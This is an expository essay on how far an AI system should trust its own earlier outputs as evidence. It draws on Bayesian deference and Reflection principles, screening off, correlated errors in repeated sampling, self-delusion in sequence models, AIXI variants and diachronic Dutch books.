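# Self-trust and deference principles for an AI system that uses its own outputs as evidence

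## The question and the concepts it needs

When a language model works through a problem in several steps, its earlier answers stay in its context, the text it reads before writing more. Developers also have models answer the same question several times or grade their own reasoning. Self-trust is an agent's disposition to treat its own present or later conclusions as likely to be right. How much self-trust is justified in an AI system is partly an engineering question about error rates. It is also a question in epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge and justified belief, where Bayesian philosophers have argued since the 1980s about how an agent should defer to experts and to its own future opinions.

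Suppose a user gives a system the source code of a program and asks whether it contains a fault. The system answers "yes, 0.8". Later the user asks again, and this time the system has both the code and its first answer. Should the first answer count as evidence? The system could ignore it and read the code afresh, move towards it as it would towards a colleague's opinion, or simply repeat it. If the system reads the code afresh, arrives at 0.8 again, and treats the two answers as independent evidence, then starting from even odds it would reach about 0.94. But both answers came from the same system reading the same code, so the extra confidence may be unjustified.

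A language model's earlier answer affects its later one. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this case in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then asked for a final answer, either leaving the model's first answer visible or replacing it with "xx". They also varied invented advice from a second model, which agreed, disagreed or was blank. Across all the kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, switched answers in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. With the first answer visible and the advice blank, it never switched. These results don't settle whether the model should have kept its answer. Keeping it was sensible if a second look would only have added random noise, but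 not if it would have caught a mistake.

### Credence, evidence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident that a program has a fault has a credence of 0.8 that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core rules for credences. At any one time, an agent's credences over a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must hold, should be non-negative and sum to 1. And when the agent learns some evidence $E$, it should conditionalize: drop every possibility incompatible with $E$ to zero, then scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. In symbols,

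$$Cr'(X) = \frac{Cr(X \cap E)}{Cr(E)}$$

where $Cr$ is the old credence function, $Cr'$ the new one, and $X \cap E$ the proposition that $X$ and $E$ are both true. The right-hand side is the agent's credence in $X$ given $E$, written $Cr(X \mid E)$. Evidence, in this simple model, is whatever the agent has just learned for certain.

Suppose the system is about to run a test on the program, and its credences look like this:

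| | Test crashes | Test passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| No fault | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The 0.1 is there because the test itself may be badly written. The system's credence in a fault is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. When the test crashes, the right-hand column drops to zero, and dividing the left-hand column by 0.4 gives 0.75 for a fault and 0.25 for no fault. If someone then tells the system again that the test crashed, its credences stay the same, because $Cr(E)$ is already 1.

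### Outputs and experts

An output is anything the system produces and can later read, such as an answer, a stated probability, a step of reasoning, or a verdict on its own work. An output is not a credence: the "0.8" in the program case is a string of characters that may not match whatever inside the system guides its behaviour.

Agolli's *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of information in a system: information that someone could recover by examining its internal states, information that shapes which conclusions it keeps, and information available to its self-assessment, meaning its judgment about whether its own conclusions are justified. A system can have information in one of these senses but not another. Agolli cites Orgad and colleagues (2025), who trained a classifier on one model's internal states to tell the model's right answers from its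 wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the classifier scored 0.85, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. This result covers one model and one set of questions, and the classifiers transferred poorly to other sets, but it is reason enough to check the assumption that a system's self-assessment has access to the information the system contains.

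The other party to the problem is the expert. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, starts from a weather forecaster. Given that her probability for rain is 60%, Elga's is also 60%. In general, an agent with credence function $P$ treats an advisor as an expert if, for every proposition $H$ and every probability function $P'$ the advisor might have,

$$P(H \mid \text{the advisor has } P') = P'(H).$$

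This is a deference principle, a rule for how an agent's credences should respond to an expert's credences. It is very strong because it demands complete deference, which Elga points out involves trusting both the forecaster's information and her judgment. If Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds, he knows something the forecaster doesn't and shouldn't simply adopt her credence. Her judgment also deserves less trust if she is drunk, however good her data. Both problems can occur in the program case. The system's first pass may have lacked a test log that has since arrived, or it may have had everything it needed but skimmed it.

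Elga reserves the word "expert" for advisors who get complete deference. In a wider sense that is now common, an expert is any probability function (an assignment of numbers to propositions), known or unknown, that an agent may let guide its own credences. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, count the objective chances and an agent's own current evidence as experts, alongside smarter and better-informed people. They write $P$ for "the expert's probabilities, whatever they are", so that an agent can defer to an expert without knowing what the expert thinks. The probability function can also be the agent's own. Pettigrew and Titelbaum (2014), in *Deference Done Right*, list both an agent's current credences and its future ones as experts.

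Deference can also be local, meaning limited to certain questions. Dorst and colleagues note that one defers to the forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Similarly, a system might have good reason to rely on its earlier outputs about array bounds but much less reason to rely on those about its own reliability.

### Why an ideal Bayesian learns nothing from its own answer

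The ideal Bayesian agent, in the strong form that matters here, knows exactly what its credences are and has conditionalized correctly on all its evidence. It is also logically omniscient. It assigns credence 1 to every logical truth, because a logical truth holds in every possibility and the agent's credences across all possibilities must sum to 1.

If this agent prints "yes, 0.8" and then reads it, it learns nothing about the program, because it was already certain that its credence in a fault was 0.8. The proposition "my credence is 0.8" rules out nothing, so conditionalizing on it is like hearing about the crashed test a second time. If the printer garbles digits at random and the page shows 0.3, the agent learns something about the printer but still nothing about the program. Reading a printed chain of reasoning also teaches it nothing about the program, because it was already certain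 of every valid step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* makes the general point that a rule requiring an agent to match its credence to what its present credence is can change a belief only if the agent does not know what it believes.

If the code and the specification together settle whether the program has the fault, a logically omniscient reader of both would have a credence of 0 or 1. An answer of 0.8 would make sense for that reader only if the fault depended on something outside the text, such as the hardware the program will run on. For a purely internal fault, an answer of 0.8 is already a sign that the system falls short of the ideal.

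### Agents for whom the question arises

Real systems fall short in more than one way, and an output can be informative for a different reason in each.

A system may be unsure of its own credences. Kumaran and colleagues drew each answer at random from the model's distribution over possible answers, so a single answer shows only roughly which option the model favors. They could read the model's confidence from the numerical scores it gave to the answer options, but on its second turn the model saw at most the letter it had chosen. An agent in that position learns something about itself from a printed answer, just as a person can learn how likely they think rain is by noticing that they are reaching for an umbrella.

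An AI system may also be unsure how well it handled its evidence. *Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Dorst, 2018) defines its title term as uncertainty about what opinions one should have. The standard example, from the philosopher David Christensen, is a doctor who settles on a diagnosis and then realises that she has not slept for 36 hours. The lab results are first-order evidence because they bear directly on the patient's illness. Her lack of sleep is higher-order evidence, which bears on whether she read those results properly. In Agolli's opening case, an agent traces a software library's code and soundly concludes that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but does not point to any error. The warning bears on the library only through what it implies about the investigation.

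Higher-order evidence of this kind is also specific to a particular reasoner. If a rested colleague reached the same diagnosis from the same results, the doctor's lack of sleep gives that colleague no reason to doubt it. Similarly, how often one system is right when it assigns a probability of 0.8 is weak evidence of how often another system is right when it does the same.

Finally, a system may be unsure of what follows from what it knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Bayesian epistemology gives the example of Einstein, who worked out in 1915 that his new theory of gravity entailed an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory without making a new observation. The usual reading of conditionalization can't account for this change, because the old data already had credence 1. A language model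 checking code is in the same position nearly all the time. The source file stays the same while the model works out more of its consequences, and the model's written reasoning may be the only record of what it has worked out.

### Two principles with one name

Two unrelated literatures each have a "reflection principle". Bas van Fraassen introduced the Bayesian one, usually called Reflection, in 1984. Under this principle, given that one's later credence in $A$ will be $x$, one's present credence in $A$ should be $x$.

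*Resource Limited Theories and their Extensions* states the local form of the logicians' reflection principle as "if the theory proves $S$, then $S$ is true". A consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic cannot prove every such statement about itself, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible. Still, it seems that anyone who uses the theory must accept the principle. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) discusses a formal version of this idea, in which anyone who accepts a sufficiently strong theory of arithmetic is committed to at least a generalised form of its reflection principle. The name "proof-theoretic reflection" distinguishes this principle from van Fraassen's.

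Both matter for self-trust, and *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, a forum post, shows how they are related. In its example, an AI acts on the output of a deduction engine and considers replacing the engine with a pseudo-random one to save energy. To see why it shouldn't, the AI seems to need the belief that what its engine proves is true, which is proof-theoretic reflection. For probabilities, the post counts a system as believing itself well calibrated if, for every statement $A$, probability $p$ and time $T$, the system's probability for "at $T$ I believe $A$ with probability $p$, and $A$ is true" is exactly $p$ times its probability for "at $T$ I believe $A$ with probability $p$". Dividing the first probability by the second gives van Fraassen's principle whenever $T$ lies in the future. The post also raises the worry that Löb's theorem, a result about provability, prevents a system from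 holding either belief at full strength.

### Present outputs, past outputs and later selves

What "trusting itself" means also depends on when the system forms the opinion it trusts. A system trusts its present output if it believes that the credence it is now stating is the one it should have. If it doubts this, it has an immediate reason to change the number, so the doubt is hard to sustain. The program case is about trust in a past output, since the 0.8 came from an earlier pass, possibly with different information. Trust in a future output matters when the system plans, for instance when it must decide whether to leave a decision to whatever it will conclude after another hour of testing.

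Spohn (2023) gives matching principles for deferring to past and future selves. The earlier self should defer to the later one if the change between them is favourable, as when the agent learns something, and the later self should defer to the earlier one if the change is unfavourable, as when the agent forgets something or gets drunk. The agent itself has to judge which kind of change it faces, and both principles can apply at once only if nothing changes.

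Spohn admits that mixed changes are harder, and language models undergo them constantly. In the program case, the system may have gained a test log between the two questions but lost the reasoning behind its first answer, keeping only "yes, 0.8". Neither its earlier nor its later self is then plainly superior, and Spohn offers no general rule for such cases. He also limits his principles to empirical rather than formal matters, so they do not cover a fault that follows from the code alone, even when the change is not mixed.

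### What an assessor has to settle, and in what order

Deciding how much weight a system should give its own outputs, or judging whether a developer decided this well, involves a sequence of tasks. The order matters because the later tasks mostly depend on the answers to the earlier ones.

1. Say what the output is evidence of. The 0.8 might carry information about the program, or only about the system that printed it, and it might repeat what the system already has.
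2. Choose a deference principle. Reflection is the natural starting point, and an assessor needs something weaker if the system doubts that its own credences are the right ones.
3. Set the weight from the track record, which means finding out how often the system's past answers of 0.8 on comparable programs were correct.
4. Check whether the answer affects the truth. If the developers repair the program whenever the system predicts a crash, the prediction helps to make itself false.
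5. Respect the limits that logic sets on what a system can prove about its own reliability, and work out what it may still assume about a version of itself that has computed for longer.
6. Test the actual model, since a principle that suits an idealised agent may describe nothing the model does. One thing to look for is whether its credences drift in a direction that an observer could have predicted.
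7. Decide what happens when an answer and the system's self-assessment disagree, as when the system still gives 0.8 for a fault but judges the reasoning behind that number to be unsound.

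## Deciding what an output is evidence of

The system in the program case finds "yes, 0.8" in its context and has to decide how to update on it. To apply Bayes' rule, it needs to know how probable that answer was if the program has the fault and if it doesn't. Both probabilities depend on how the answer came about. The answer may summarise evidence the system still has, report the result of a computation the system couldn't foresee, or be an act, such as a guess the system made because it had to write something. One output can be more than one of these.

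### A summary of evidence already held

Suppose the system starts with even odds that some code has a fault, and the code is four times as likely to look the way it does with the fault as without it. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio gives 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8. The system prints that number and reads it back. The printout adds no new information about the code, but if the system treats it as independent evidence of the same strength, it multiplies by 4 again and reaches 16 to 1, or 0.94. Doing this once more takes it to 64 to 1, or 0.985.

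An AI system is double counting if its confidence rises each time it rereads an output while its inputs stay the same. This is harder to spot when the copies look different. For example, an agent might write "the parser probably has a fault" in its notes, draft a plan that relies on the note, and later find that the two documents agree, though only because the plan was based on the note.

The printout adds nothing because the code screens it off. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, takes this notion from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. $C$ screens off $B$ from $A$ if $B$ on its own makes $A$ more probable, but makes no difference once $C$ is known:

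$$\Pr(A \mid B) > \Pr(A), \qquad \Pr(A \mid B \wedge C) = \Pr(A \mid C).$$

A suspect's fingerprints are evidence of guilt because they show that she was at the scene. A detective who already knows that she was there during the crime learns nothing from them. Similarly, the output "yes, 0.8" is new evidence for a colleague who hasn't seen the code, but not for a system that has already weighed the code properly.

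Weatherson asks whether the screening could run the other way. Someone judges that $p$ on the basis of evidence $E$, and knows that she has made this judgment (call that fact $J$). $J$ seems to support $p$, since it would for anyone who thought her rational and well informed. Counting both $E$ and $J$ looks like double counting, but ignoring $E$ looks wrong too. She could avoid the problem by letting $E$ screen off $J$, or by letting $J$ screen off $E$, so that her judgment stands in for everything that went into it.

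Weatherson rejects this last view but argues that several well-known positions need it. One is David Christensen's position on higher-order evidence. Suppose someone makes a valid deduction and then learns that she has taken a drug that impairs most people's logic. Christensen thinks she should become less confident in her conclusion. But her premises still entail it, so if she can still use them, it is hard to see why the drug should lower her confidence. If her only remaining evidence is that she judged the conclusion to follow, the drug gives her a strong reason to doubt it. Another such position is that two equally good reasoners who disagree about the same evidence should give both opinions equal weight. Their judgments cancel out, so if the original evidence still counts, it favours whoever read it correctly.

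Weatherson's main objection is a regress. Once $J$ has replaced $E$, the agent makes a new judgment on the basis of $J$. By the same rule that judgment replaces $J$, and so on until she has no evidence left. A defender could answer that a rational agent only makes judgments she would stand by after learning that she had made them. Weatherson replies with a slightly overconfident baseball fan. When the fan's credence is $x$, the credence the evidence supports is

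$$y = x + \frac{\sin(2\pi x)}{50},$$

so a credence of 0.8 should really be about 0.78. The only credences that survive the correction are 0, ½ and 1. The defender's rule would therefore forbid the fan from being fairly confident that the much stronger team will win, which is absurd. The defender could instead stop the regress after the first judgment, but would then have to explain why an agent should correct her judgments for bias and never correct her corrections.

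The regress is a good argument against a universal rule that judgments replace evidence. Another of Weatherson's objections has less force for real systems. If a judgment screened off its evidence, an agent who doubted her arithmetic could have a credence below 1 that 70 × 0.6 = 42, which Bayesian theory forbids. Language models already violate that requirement. For them, the practical issue is whether the system can still get from the code what it got the first time. If the code is in context and the system can read it as well as before, the code should screen off the answer. If only "yes, 0.8" is left, the system should count that answer once, as the only remaining trace of the code. When the code is available again, the system should work from it rather than multiply the two together, unless the earlier pass might have found something that a new one would miss.

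### A report of a computation

A system that reads "8,051 = 83 × 97" in its own earlier output may learn something, even though the number alone determines its factors. A bounded reasoner, one with limited computing power, may not know the factors until the search finishes, so the line is informative in the way a calculator's display is. Treating such an output as a mere summary would ignore the work that produced it. Here the system can also multiply the factors itself, after which it no longer needs the earlier line as evidence. Most answers are harder to check, so rerunning the computation to see whether the results agree is a tempting substitute.

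Agreement between runs adds less evidence the more the runs share their errors. Suppose each reading of the code gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whether or not there is a fault, and let $r$ be the correlation between one reading being right and the other being right. Both are right with probability $0.64 + 0.16r$ and both are wrong with probability $0.04 + 0.16r$. Starting from even odds, two verdicts of "fault" justify a credence of 0.94 if $r = 0$, about 0.89 if $r = 0.3$, about 0.81 if $r = 0.9$, and 0.8 if $r = 1$, when the second reading always repeats the first.

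Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. For repeated answers, the number comes from the variance of their average. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the fraction of $n$ answers that are right, when each is right with probability $p$, as

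$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr).$$

With $m$ independent answers the variance would be $p(1-p)/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent samples:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

For 40 answers and $r = 0.3$, the effective number is 40/12.7, or about 3. More sampling barely helps, because it cannot raise the effective number above $1/r$, which is 3.3 here.

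The credence a vote supports depends on how the errors are shared as well as how strongly they correlate, so this number should not be put back into Bayes' rule as if the system had heard from three witnesses. Suppose forty answers, each right 80% of the time with $r = 0.3$, all report a fault. The correlation might arise because, three times in ten, the system settles on one reading and repeats it forty times. Unanimity then almost certainly means that this has happened, and the vote supports a credence of only 0.80. The correlation might instead arise because the system's success rate varies smoothly from one program to another. Under the standard model of that kind, which *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) applies to trading signals from language models, the same vote supports a credence above 0.99.

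Measured correlations can be very high. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, studied Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate roughly. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 problems from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into the model's overall bias $\mu$, a further error shared by all of that model's answers to the same question, and a remainder specific to the one answer. If $A$ is the variance of the shared part across questions and $B$ the average variance of the remainder, averaging $n$ answers gives an expected squared error of

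$$\mu^2 + A + \frac{B}{n}.$$

Extra samples shrink only the last term. The errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, so thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74–79%.

That correlation is across questions. On any one question, the answers scattered independently around the model's own typical answer, which was often badly wrong. A system can therefore use repeated sampling to learn what it tends to say, but this is a poor way to check whether it is right. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that three rounds of debate between copies of a model reduced the spread of answers by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged, so the new consensus was not a sign of accuracy.

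Using different models helps somewhat. In the same study, answers from different models correlated at 0.591, so thirty of them provide about as much evidence as 1.65 independent answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models from seven families was equivalent to about two independent judges.

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) estimates the correlation between repeated attempts at olympiad mathematics problems, and all nineteen estimates are negative. These estimates are no reason to treat repeated attempts as independent, because the method guarantees a negative result. It estimates the success probability $p$ for each problem from the same $n$ attempts that supply the correlation, which reduces the formula to $-1/(n-1)$ however many attempts succeed. Eight attempts always give −0.143 and three always give −0.5, the values the paper reports.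 The method also leaves out problems that the model always or never solved, where shared errors would show up most clearly.

### An act of the system

Sometimes the system writes an answer that doesn't depend on the facts. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a language model that has to name the author of a research paper, doesn't know, and guesses "Maxwell". The text it then has to continue names Maxwell as the author. The model learned to predict text written by people, who usually know who the author is when they name one, so it infers that Maxwell probably did write the paper and builds on the guess.

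*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this error with a game involving two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the ones before it, learns from records of the expert's play, but the records don't show where the prize was before the expert chose. The model then has to play the game itself.

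1. The model doesn't know where the prize is, so it predicts that the expert would open either box with probability ½. It draws from that prediction and picks box 1.
2. It conditions on its choice as it would on an expert's. An expert picks box 1 with probability 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it isn't, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{picks 1}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1.$$

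3. It now predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. It would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2. The correct probability is still ½.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Its source is a confounder, a hidden variable that influences both the expert's choice and what is in the opened box. The model's own choice had no connection to that variable. To remove the error, they treat the choice as an intervention, written $do(a)$, which means that something outside the expert's usual decision process set the action to $a$. If $\theta$ is the position of the prize and $o$ is what the player finds, then

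$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a),$$
$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The intervention removes the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, so the choice itself is not evidence about the prize, though what the player finds still is. Under the corrected model, a frog in box 1 implies that the prize is in box 2. The deluded model has no coherent response to finding a frog, because it assigned that outcome zero probability.

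Ortega and colleagues also ran a noisier version with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best one with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the model conditions on its own choices, choosing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, compared with any other, by 6. A loss should cut those odds to a third, so choosing a machine and losing still doubles them. Over twenty rounds, one of three runs with conditioning played the same wrong machine from the third pull on, another mostly played a wrong machine, and only one found the best. All three runs with interventions ended on the best machine. Three runs are more an illustration than a test, but they show a useful symptom to look for, which is that the system repeats its early choices even when the results go against them.

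How much the correction matters depends on the causal structure. If the model can see the otherwise hidden variable, or can infer it almost completely from its observations, conditioning on the action and intervening on it give nearly the same result. The two also agree if the action itself determines where the prize is, as when an answer alters the facts it describes, because the action then does show where the prize is.

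Ortega and colleagues' conclusion that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects" is right for the boxes but would be too strong for a bounded system's computations. The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ drops out for the boxes because the model was equally likely to pick box 1 wherever the prize was. In the program case, the system read the code, so it is more likely to answer "fault" if there is one. The system should treat that answer as evidence only if it no longer has the code or can't fully work through it, and it should then use its own likelihoods, 0.8 against 0.2 in the example above. The delusion comes from using the expert's likelihood for something the system wrote.

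Training can reduce the problem. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act and then having the expert reveal what they would have done, so that the model learns from the expert's choice while its own stays in the record. This requires an available expert, since recordings alone are not enough. Douglas and colleagues instead retrained a small model on its own attempts at a game, with failures labelled as failures. The game was to open a padlock with 15 switches, whose code had ten fixed positions and five that changed each time. Experts knew the whole code, so the model had learned to expect success as soon as someone had set the last five switches. Retraining reduced their measure of delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. They did not test this on a full-scale language model.

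A model can treat its own words differently from other text only if it can tell them apart. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models can do this after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Five models each read answers to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some written by the other four. Every model was more certain of the next word when reading its own text. The one base model (a model before post-training) tested this way showed almost no difference. This is evidence that the post-trained models recognise their own text, but not that they discount it. The greater certainty could even be a sign of self-delusion, or it could simply mean that the text matches what the model would have written.

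### Agents that predict their own actions

The same issue arises in the theory of ideal agents. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every environment in a very broad computable class and gives simpler ones more weight. It treats its own actions as inputs from outside, so they are never evidence about the environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant, joint AIXI, that predicts its actions and observations as a single sequence. A hypothesis about the world then gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions well, even if those actions had nothing to do with the environment.

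Wyeth and Hutter tested this on an environment that simply repeats the agent's last action back to it. They proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never learns the pattern, while standard AIXI's does. An adversary picks the actions in the proof, and the two don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. They also found a partial fix, which is to rescale the predictor's probabilities so that they always sum to 1. The predictor then eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions.

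Another agent, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), the 2023 proof that this agent eventually acts optimally relied on unjustified assumptions. The 2026 paper proves a slightly weaker result for a version that sometimes acts at random.

Keeping an agent's actions out of its evidence also has a drawback, because it discards what those actions reveal about similar agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a real agent's environment may contain others with a similar policy. If ten copies of one model review the same program, a copy that answers "fault" has good reason to expect the same answer from the other nine, although its answer doesn't cause theirs.

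Some philosophers deny that an agent can have credences about its own acts while it is choosing among them. Isaac Levi called this thesis "deliberation crowds out prediction", and Wolfgang Spohn also defended it. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) examines two of their arguments. One assumes that credences are tied to betting rates, and the other is that such credences would be useless to the agent in making the choice. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* illustrates betting on one's own act with a diner choosing between red and white wine. If someone offers her a large enough prize for choosing red, she can accept the bet at almost any odds and then choose red. Her bet shows how much she wants the prize compared with the white wine, but not how likely she thought she was to choose red.

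Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the thesis against Rabinowicz. Hájek and James Joyce both reject it, and Hájek suggests several theoretical uses for credences about one's options. Liu and Price, in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, think much of the disagreement is about words. On their account, the thesis holds if credences are defined by betting behaviour but fails if that definition is trivially extended.

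This dispute matters less for self-trust than it might seem. Once an answer is in the context, the system is no longer choosing it, so even Levi's thesis allows the system to have a credence about what the answer shows. The system doesn't choose its later credences either, so when it plans another hour of testing, it can estimate what it is likely to believe afterwards.

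## Requiring present beliefs to match expected later beliefs

Suppose the system gives even odds that the program has a fault and is about to run the crash test described earlier. It can already work out what it will believe afterwards: its credence in a fault will be 0.75 if the test crashes and 1/3 if it passes. Van Fraassen's Reflection principle connects those later credences to the present one. If $P_0$ is an agent's credence function now and $P_1$ is its credence function at some later time, Reflection requires

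$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = x) = x$$

for every proposition $A$ and every value $x$ that the agent thinks $P_1(A)$ might take. In other words, the agent should treat its later self as an expert on everything.

### Deriving Reflection

Reflection follows from the rules of probability for an agent that is certain it will learn which proposition in a partition is true, learn nothing more, and then conditionalize on what it learned. A partition is a set of propositions $E_1, \dots, E_n$, exactly one of which is true.

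1. If $E_i$ is the true member, the agent's later credence in $A$ will be $P_0(A \mid E_i)$.
2. So $P_1(A) = x$ holds exactly when the true member is one for which $P_0(A \mid E_i) = x$.
3. Adding up over just those members gives

$$P_0(A \wedge P_1(A) = x) = \sum_i P_0(A \mid E_i)\,P_0(E_i) = x \sum_i P_0(E_i) = x\,P_0(P_1(A) = x).$$

4. Dividing both sides by $P_0(P_1(A) = x)$ gives Reflection.

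In the program case, the partition is "the test crashes" and "the test passes". The two results lead to different credences, so learning that the later credence will be 0.75 amounts to learning that the test will crash. The system's present credence in a fault, given a crash, is also 0.75.

Reflection also fixes the average of the possible later credences, each weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is:

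$$\sum_x x\,P_0(P_1(A) = x) = \sum_x P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = x)\,P_0(P_1(A) = x) = P_0(A).$$

The first step uses Reflection and the second uses the law of total probability. The result is the martingale property, which says that the average later credence equals the present one. The system assigns probability 0.4 to a crash and 0.6 to a pass, so its average later credence is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.5, the same as its present credence. If the average had been 0.6, the system should already have raised its credence.

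An agent with the martingale property can still know which way its credence will probably move. Here the system has a 60% chance of becoming less confident. But its credence would fall by only about 0.17 after a pass and would rise by 0.25 after a crash, so the expected change is zero.

The martingale property is also weaker than Reflection. Suppose a system's credence in a fault is 0.5 and is equally likely to move to 0.9 or 0.1, but the system thinks the chance of a fault would be 0.7 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Its average later credence is still 0.5, so it satisfies the martingale property, but it violates Reflection because it expects to overreact to whatever it learns. An assessor who checked only for drift would miss this.

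### The Dutch book argument

Van Fraassen argued for Reflection with a diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets placed at different times that guarantees the agent a loss even though it considers each bet fair when it accepts it. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sets out the bets in general form. For a numerical example, suppose the system thinks there is a 50% chance that its credence in a fault will be 0.9 tomorrow, but its present credence in a fault, conditional on that happening, is only 0.6. A bookmaker can then proceed as follows.

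1. Today the bookmaker pays the system 60 cents for a ticket that obliges the system to pay $1 if the program has a fault. They cancel the sale if tomorrow's credence is anything other than 0.9.
2. They also bet 15 cents at even odds on tomorrow's credence. The system wins if it is 0.9 and the bookmaker wins if it is not.
3. If tomorrow's credence is 0.9, the bookmaker sells the system a similar ticket for 90 cents.

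If the credence reaches 0.9, the two tickets cancel out, but the system has sold one for 60 cents and bought the other for 90. It wins back 15 cents of that 30-cent loss on the side bet, which leaves it 15 cents poorer. If the credence does not reach 0.9, the system loses 15 cents on the side bet.

David Christensen objected in 1991 that such a loss does not show that the agent is irrational. Bets made at one time can show that an agent's beliefs conflict with each other, but bets made on different days show only that its earlier beliefs conflict with its later ones. Changing one's mind is not irrational, just as disagreement between two people is not.

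Briggs replies that some coherence over time does matter, because an agent that reasons and plans needs its earlier and later selves to fit together better than two strangers do. The objection would also undermine a common argument for conditionalization, since many Bayesians justify that rule by using nearly the same bets against an agent that plans to violate it. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, describes how some authors conclude from the implausibility of Reflection that something must be wrong with all diachronic Dutch books. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher raised a different objection, that an agent who saw the whole series of bets coming would refuse the first one, but Briggs thinks Brian Skyrms answered them.

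Her solution keeps the argument for conditionalization and rejects the one for Reflection. She holds the bets fixed and asks how they would turn out in every possible world, including worlds where the agent has different credences and would never have accepted them. The bets against an agent that violates conditionalization lose it money in all of these worlds, provided it can't mistake its evidence, but the bets against an agent that violates Reflection lose it money in only some. For example, suppose tomorrow's credence is 0.5, so the system has made only the first two bets and has lost 15 cents. Those same two bets would have earned it 75 cents in a world where its credence had reached 0.9 and the program had no fault.

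Briggs therefore distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. An agent that violates Reflection suspects that it will fail to conditionalize, and it may be reasonable to suspect this. It would be odd to require a system to ignore good evidence that its judgment will get worse just because a bookmaker could exploit the change.

 

Van Fraassen (1995) later defended Reflection without relying on Dutch books. He observed that most of his critics' counterexamples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would disorder his mind.

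### How each condition can fail

The derivation assumes that the agent keeps its information, updates by conditionalization, is certain that it will do so, and can tell what it has learned. Reflection can fail if any of these assumptions is false.

Forgetting is the simplest problem case for Reflection. In William Talbott's example, someone is eating spaghetti for dinner and knows that she will later forget the meal. She will remember only that she has spaghetti for 10% of her dinners, so her later credence that she had it tonight will be 0.10. Reflection would require her to have that credence now, even though she can see that she is eating spaghetti.

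An agent can also become unable to rely on an intact memory. Frank Arntzenius imagines monks who toss a coin to decide whether a traveller reaches Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the journey with false memories of the mountains. She goes through the mountains, and nobody alters her memories. Once she arrives, she can't rule out that her memories are false, so her credence that she came through the mountains drops from 1 to ½. A system that can't tell whether someone has edited its notes is in much the same position.

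Elga describes another kind of loss, losing track of time. A passenger without a watch is 50% confident that a train will come, and sure that if it comes, it will arrive in exactly an hour. After 55 minutes, she thinks the hour may already be over, so her confidence has fallen to 40%. She could have predicted this fall at the start, but it gave her no reason to be less confident then.

In Christensen's best-known counterexample, a person loses no information but updates badly. A drug called LSQ makes anyone who takes it 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is sure she is about to take LSQ knows what her later credence will be, so under Reflection she should already be 99% confident that she can fly.

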